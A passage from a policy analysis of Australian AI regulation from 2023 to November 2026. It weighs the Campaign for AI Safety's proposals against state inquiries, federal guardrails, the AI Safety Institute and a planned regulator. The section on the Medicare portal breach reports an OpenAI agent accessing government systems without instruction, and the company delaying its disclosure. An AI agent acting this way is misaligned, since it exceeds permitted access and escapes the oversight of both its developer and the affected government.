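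New South Wales also had no leading developers to regulate, so its most useful power was over what its own agencies bought. Besides the limits on government use and the licensing rule, the campaign proposed clauses for government contracts. These would require sellers to tell the state about newly discovered safety problems and any lawsuits, document their training data, let the government keep ownership of its data, and explain how their models made decisions. The campaign itself said that developers did not understand how their models worked, so an agency that applied the last clause strictly could not have bought a large language model.

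The campaign supported its case for caution with Robodebt, the federal scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients who often did not owe it. Robodebt did terrible damage, but it only averaged people's annual income, a calculation anyone could check. It is a good argument for human oversight and a right of appeal, but it has little to do with the danger of opaque or very capable AI.

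Other requests were well within the state's powers. The campaign wanted the state to add safety to the mandatory principles in its AI ethics policy, which predated ChatGPT, to end public bodies' use of facial recognition, and to make the Department of Education's guidelines on generative AI compulsory throughout the public service. It also asked the state to redirect industry funding and research grants to AI safety, arguing that businesses were already adopting AI enthusiastically and did not need subsidies. If the state still chose to help them, the money should go to local firms for work such as cybersecurity reviews and ethics training, not for access to AI tools.

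The campaign was less convincing on jobs. The state's Productivity Commission expected new work to more than make up for the jobs lost to automation. The campaign replied that a few highly skilled workers and the owners of the technology might take most of the gains, and pointed to years of weak wage growth. But wage growth had weakened well before generative AI, and the campaign admitted that the causes were "not well understood". It suggested that the state might have to adjust taxes and welfare, although the federal government controls income tax and unemployment payments.

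The Campaign for AI Safety reported in its September newsletter that it had made a submission to a South Australian parliamentary select committee that was also studying AI. It thanked Sue Anne Wong for her work on the submission but did not describe the contents, so it is harder to say what the campaign wanted from the state.

### What came of the inquiries

The South Australian committee reported in November 2023 and the New South Wales committee in July 2024. It is unclear whether either report cites the campaign. A citation would be weak evidence of influence, because committees often cite submissions whose advice they do not follow.

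One recommendation in New South Wales resembles a request from the campaign. The committee asked the state government to press the Australian government for better copyright protection in the creative industries, given the challenges of generative AI. The state government accepted this, as the Australian Writers' Guild reported in *AWG welcomes NSW Government response to AI recommendations*. The guild had made its own submission to the inquiry, and its members had an obvious interest in the outcome, so the committee did not need the campaign to raise the issue. The recommendation was also much weaker than the campaign's nine proposals, because it committed the state only to lobbying. Its stated purpose was to protect creative workers.

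The committee also asked the state to look into creating an office for AI, and the NSW Government later set one up. Jihad Dib, the minister for digital government, said it would lead the state's use of AI and set out how to adopt the technology safely. The office could take up some of the campaign's ideas about procurement, but its job is to help government agencies use AI, and it does not license developers or restrict what they train.

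## How the federal government responded, from 2023 to November 2026

Husic had until the end of October 2023 to answer Samoylov's petition, EN5163. The House of Representatives expects ministers to reply in writing but has no penalty for those who don't. It is unclear exactly what the petition asked for, how many people signed it, or whether Husic answered. The petition's presentation to the House is little evidence of public support, because a petition needs only one signature to be presented.

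### The interim response

The government accepted part of the campaign's assessment of the risks before it answered the consultation. In November 2023 Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which more than two dozen countries agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". That July, Husic had reportedly dismissed such fears as "darkly negative". The declaration committed Australia to cooperate with other countries on these risks but not to pass any particular law.

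Husic released the interim response on 17 January 2024. The government had concluded that existing laws did not adequately address the risks of AI, and had decided to regulate it instead of relying only on voluntary commitments. Husic also told reporters, in *Press conference on action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, that AI had already "helped in a lot of ways". *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*, a summary by the law firm Mallesons, noted that the government had not yet decided whether to amend existing laws or try something else.

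The government proposed to consider mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, covering testing, transparency and accountability. Low-risk uses could continue largely undisturbed. In the meantime, the government would write a voluntary safety standard with industry and appoint a temporary expert group to advise on the guardrails.

The guardrails might require a developer to test and document a system, but not to get permission to train one, so they were neither a moratorium nor a licensing scheme. The government left open whether frontier models needed separate duties. The expert group was temporary and had no power over companies, unlike the safety body the campaign wanted.

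The government mostly grouped the submissions by theme, but it cited some by name. Campbell (2024) reported in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response* that one of these came from ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making. It is unclear whether the government also cited the campaign.

### Seoul and the mandatory guardrails

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Australia signed a statement on the science of AI safety with nine other countries and the European Union. The signatories backed the creation of AI safety institutes but set no deadline. Australian campaigners took the statement as a promise that Australia would build one. That November, Australia joined an international network of AI safety institutes, although it had no institute of its own.

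The government moved faster on the guardrails. In September 2024 it published a paper proposing ten of them, along with the voluntary standard. The public had four weeks, until 4 October, to comment on the paper (Australian Government, 2024). Husic said that Australians wanted stronger protections and that "we've heard that, we've listened".

Among other things, developers and the organisations using their systems would have to manage risks, test systems before release, monitor them afterwards and keep records that outsiders could check. A system could count as high-risk because of its use, as in the 2023 discussion paper, or because it was a general-purpose model whose uses and risks nobody could fully foresee. The second criterion addressed the main weakness of the 2023 tiers, since the Californian company's model would have come under the guardrails whether its customer was a hospital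 or a law firm.

The government's main answer to the risk of losing control of AI was the fifth guardrail, which required human oversight: people had to be able to understand what a system was doing and intervene when necessary. This is a sensible rule for a diagnostic tool that a doctor supervises. The campaign, however, feared systems that even their developers could not control, and a legal duty to control such a system is useful only if someone knows how. The campaign's solution was not to build such systems until someone knew how to control them.

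The guardrails had more in common with licensing. Under the tenth guardrail, companies would have to show through a conformity assessment that their systems met the rules. If the government had required an outside body to do the assessment before release, it would have worked much like a licence to sell a system, though not a licence to train one. The government also asked whether to put the guardrails into existing laws, a framework law or a new AI Act, which could have come with its own regulator.

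### The change of course

The guardrails never became law. In November 2024 a Senate committee on adopting AI recommended dedicated legislation for high-risk AI across the economy, with large language models listed as high-risk. The government had introduced no such bill by the May 2025 election. Husic then lost his place in the ministry, and Tim Ayres became industry minister. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission advised the government to pause work on the guardrails until it had checked which harms existing laws could not handle. The commission estimated that AI could add more than $116 billion to the economy over a decade and worried that poorly designed rules would put some of that gain at risk.

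In the National AI Plan of December 2025, the government largely took that advice. It dropped its plan to legislate the ten guardrails and said it would rely on existing laws, with targeted changes where it found gaps. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, describes the protections as "proportionate, targeted and responsive to emerging AI risks" and promises certainty for business. The government also dropped a permanent expert advisory body on AI that it had funded in the 2024 budget.

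There is a reasonable case for this approach. A bank that discriminates against loan applicants breaks the law whether a clerk or a program makes the decision, and a separate AI law might only duplicate rules the bank already has to follow. Parliament could also easily write a law that fits one generation of technology and is out of date a few years later.

Critics wanted the government to keep the guardrails. Husic, now a backbencher, argued for an AI Act covering the whole economy, and before the election the group Australians for AI Safety had asked for an Act and an independent safety institute. The government's own conclusion in January 2024 that existing laws were inadequate supported their case. Those laws mostly dealt with harm after it happened, and none required a developer to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The government's approach was easier to defend for harms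 such as unfair lending than for the dangers that concerned the campaign.

### An institute without powers

The government did do one thing the campaign had asked for in general terms. In November 2025, a week before the plan came out, it announced the Australian AI Safety Institute and set aside $29.9 million for it. Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, wrote in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that the institute would evaluate emerging AI capabilities, share information and support "timely actions" on risks. Charlton expected it to work directly with government agencies and help identify where more regulation was needed, according to The QLDR's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*. In the same report, Microsoft Australia's national security officer called independent expert advice critical to making effective rules.

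The institute was not a regulator and could not force a company to hand over a model. Its value would depend on whether developers cooperated and whether the government was willing to act on its warnings. By July 2026 it had only recently gained a general manager.

The Australian Government (2026) replied to the Senate committee in April 2026, 17 months after the committee reported. It described a policy of "ongoing review and adaptation of laws", well short of the dedicated legislation the senators had recommended. It also wanted to give Australians the confidence to adopt AI responsibly, much as it had in the 2023 discussion paper.

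### Back to legislation

Three months later the government changed course again. In a mid-July speech at the University of Sydney, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that it would legislate national standards for AI. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft them, and the government expected to introduce the legislation in early 2027. The most concrete plans were to regulate data centres' energy use and to have AI companies compensate Australian creators, as Information Age reported in *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. Albanese also warned against leaving national security to "the control of foreign monopolies".

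In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised a "world-leading" framework that would capture the opportunities of AI, share its benefits and keep Australians safe. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* described the Office of AI's job as managing the design of the standards and coordinating AI work across the government. It was therefore a policy office, and companies did not need its approval for anything.

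The following week, ministers published a list of AI "safety priorities". Fraser (2026), writing for ADM+S, welcomed the renewed energy and reported that the list included a digital duty of care, more privacy reform, safety at work, a framework for automated decisions by government, and consumer problems such as surveillance pricing, where a seller uses personal data to set each customer's price. None of the items he named dealt with training frontier models. The government was again willing to legislate, but mostly on matters that had little to do with the campaign's three proposals.

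### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching health and medical statistics breached the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a web portal for data on Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed public and non-public material, and the government did not find out until later. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* called this the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent accessing a government website without human instruction.

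The agent also reached three other government systems. OpenAI learned of the incident in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox, according to White and to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that draws on Guardian and Reuters reporting. Albanese made the breach public about two weeks later, while at the United Nations in New York. Emails and text messages reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later revealed delays on the Australian side as well.

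Albanese called the direct consequences minor, because there was no sign that the agent had obtained anyone's personal details. He added that a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious. OpenAI apologised and said the breach was unintentional. In its *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review, the prime minister's department (PM&C) attributed the incident to "a non-public OpenAI model undertaking mis-aligned activity", meaning that the model had behaved in a way its developer did not intend.

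The breach made the campaign's general warning look better than it had in 2023, but most of the campaign's specific rules would not have prevented it. Limits on what the government could use or who could supply AI to Australians would have made no difference, because the model was not on sale and no Australian agency had chosen to use it. An American licence might have required OpenAI to watch its agents more closely. A worldwide halt at the level of GPT-4 would almost certainly have prevented the breach, but Australia could not have imposed one.

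A federal parliamentary committee on AI, set up that August with members from both major parties, sent Albanese its early advice on 12 October. It wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also recommended letting companies train new models in Australia only if security agencies get early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This condition comes close to a licence, since a company would have to satisfy the government before training. But it would apply only to training in Australia, and the model that breached the portal belonged to an American company.

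Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such incidents. He said the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop a training run if a model went online in a way it was not supposed to.

### The regulator announced in November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. He said the government's task was to make sure that "we shape AI rather than AI shape us". The regulator would enforce safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, and companies that did not comply would face significant penalties. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and rapidly notify the government of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards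 for AI developers* (2026). Bot Mutiny listed further duties under consideration, including publishing a safety and security framework.

Officials said the AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company that refused to let anyone check its models could face a penalty, which would remove the institute's main weakness. Of the campaign's three proposals, the government came closest to adopting the safety body. The planned regulator is more definite than anything in the campaign's summary of its federal submission.

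The government did not announce a licensing scheme or anything resembling a moratorium. Companies would have duties to meet, but the announcement did not require them to get official permission before training or releasing a model. The arrangement would still amount to licensing if the detailed rules required evaluators to finish their work before release and let the regulator block a model that failed.

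The plan could affect OpenAI much more than a ban on development in Australia would have, because the duties apply to companies that operate in the country, wherever they train their models. But the government still has to define "operating". The term probably covers a company that sells access to a Sydney law firm, but it might not cover one with no Australian customers, even if that company's agent accessed an Australian website. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws. The reporting rule would at least have addressed the delay of weeks between OpenAI discovering the breach and sending its email.

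Albanese also released the rapid review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. The review advised the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and to consider options for criminal law reform, so accepting this advice did not commit it to either. The options included criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation and a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said it should "never be the case" that someone could argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

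The campaign had also wanted criminal penalties, but for training a prohibited model, whether or not it hurt anyone. The offence in the review would let companies build the model and punish them afterwards if their carelessness caused harm. That is easier to justify to a court because harm has already occurred, but like the lawsuits the campaign supported, it would do little about a catastrophe.

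Some critics doubted that fines would be enough. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, whom Bot Mutiny quoted from the Guardian, wanted the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable because it was "almost impossible to fine them enough". The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, was more concerned about staffing. Its chief executive, Prins Ralston, asked where the plan provided for people qualified to test models and investigate incidents. The question is fair, because the institute would be evaluating the products of some of the richest companies in the world on a budget of about $30 million.

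Two weeks later the parliamentary committee published its final report, with more than 40 recommendations. They covered a new safety regulator and payments for copyright holders, among other things, according to Dynamic Business's *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The committee also supported building the capacity to train frontier AI in Australia, with conditions on the companies involved and some computing power reserved for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. In 2023 the campaign could argue that Australia would lose little from a ban because hardly anyone was developing advanced AI there. That argument will no longer hold if the government follows the committee's advice.
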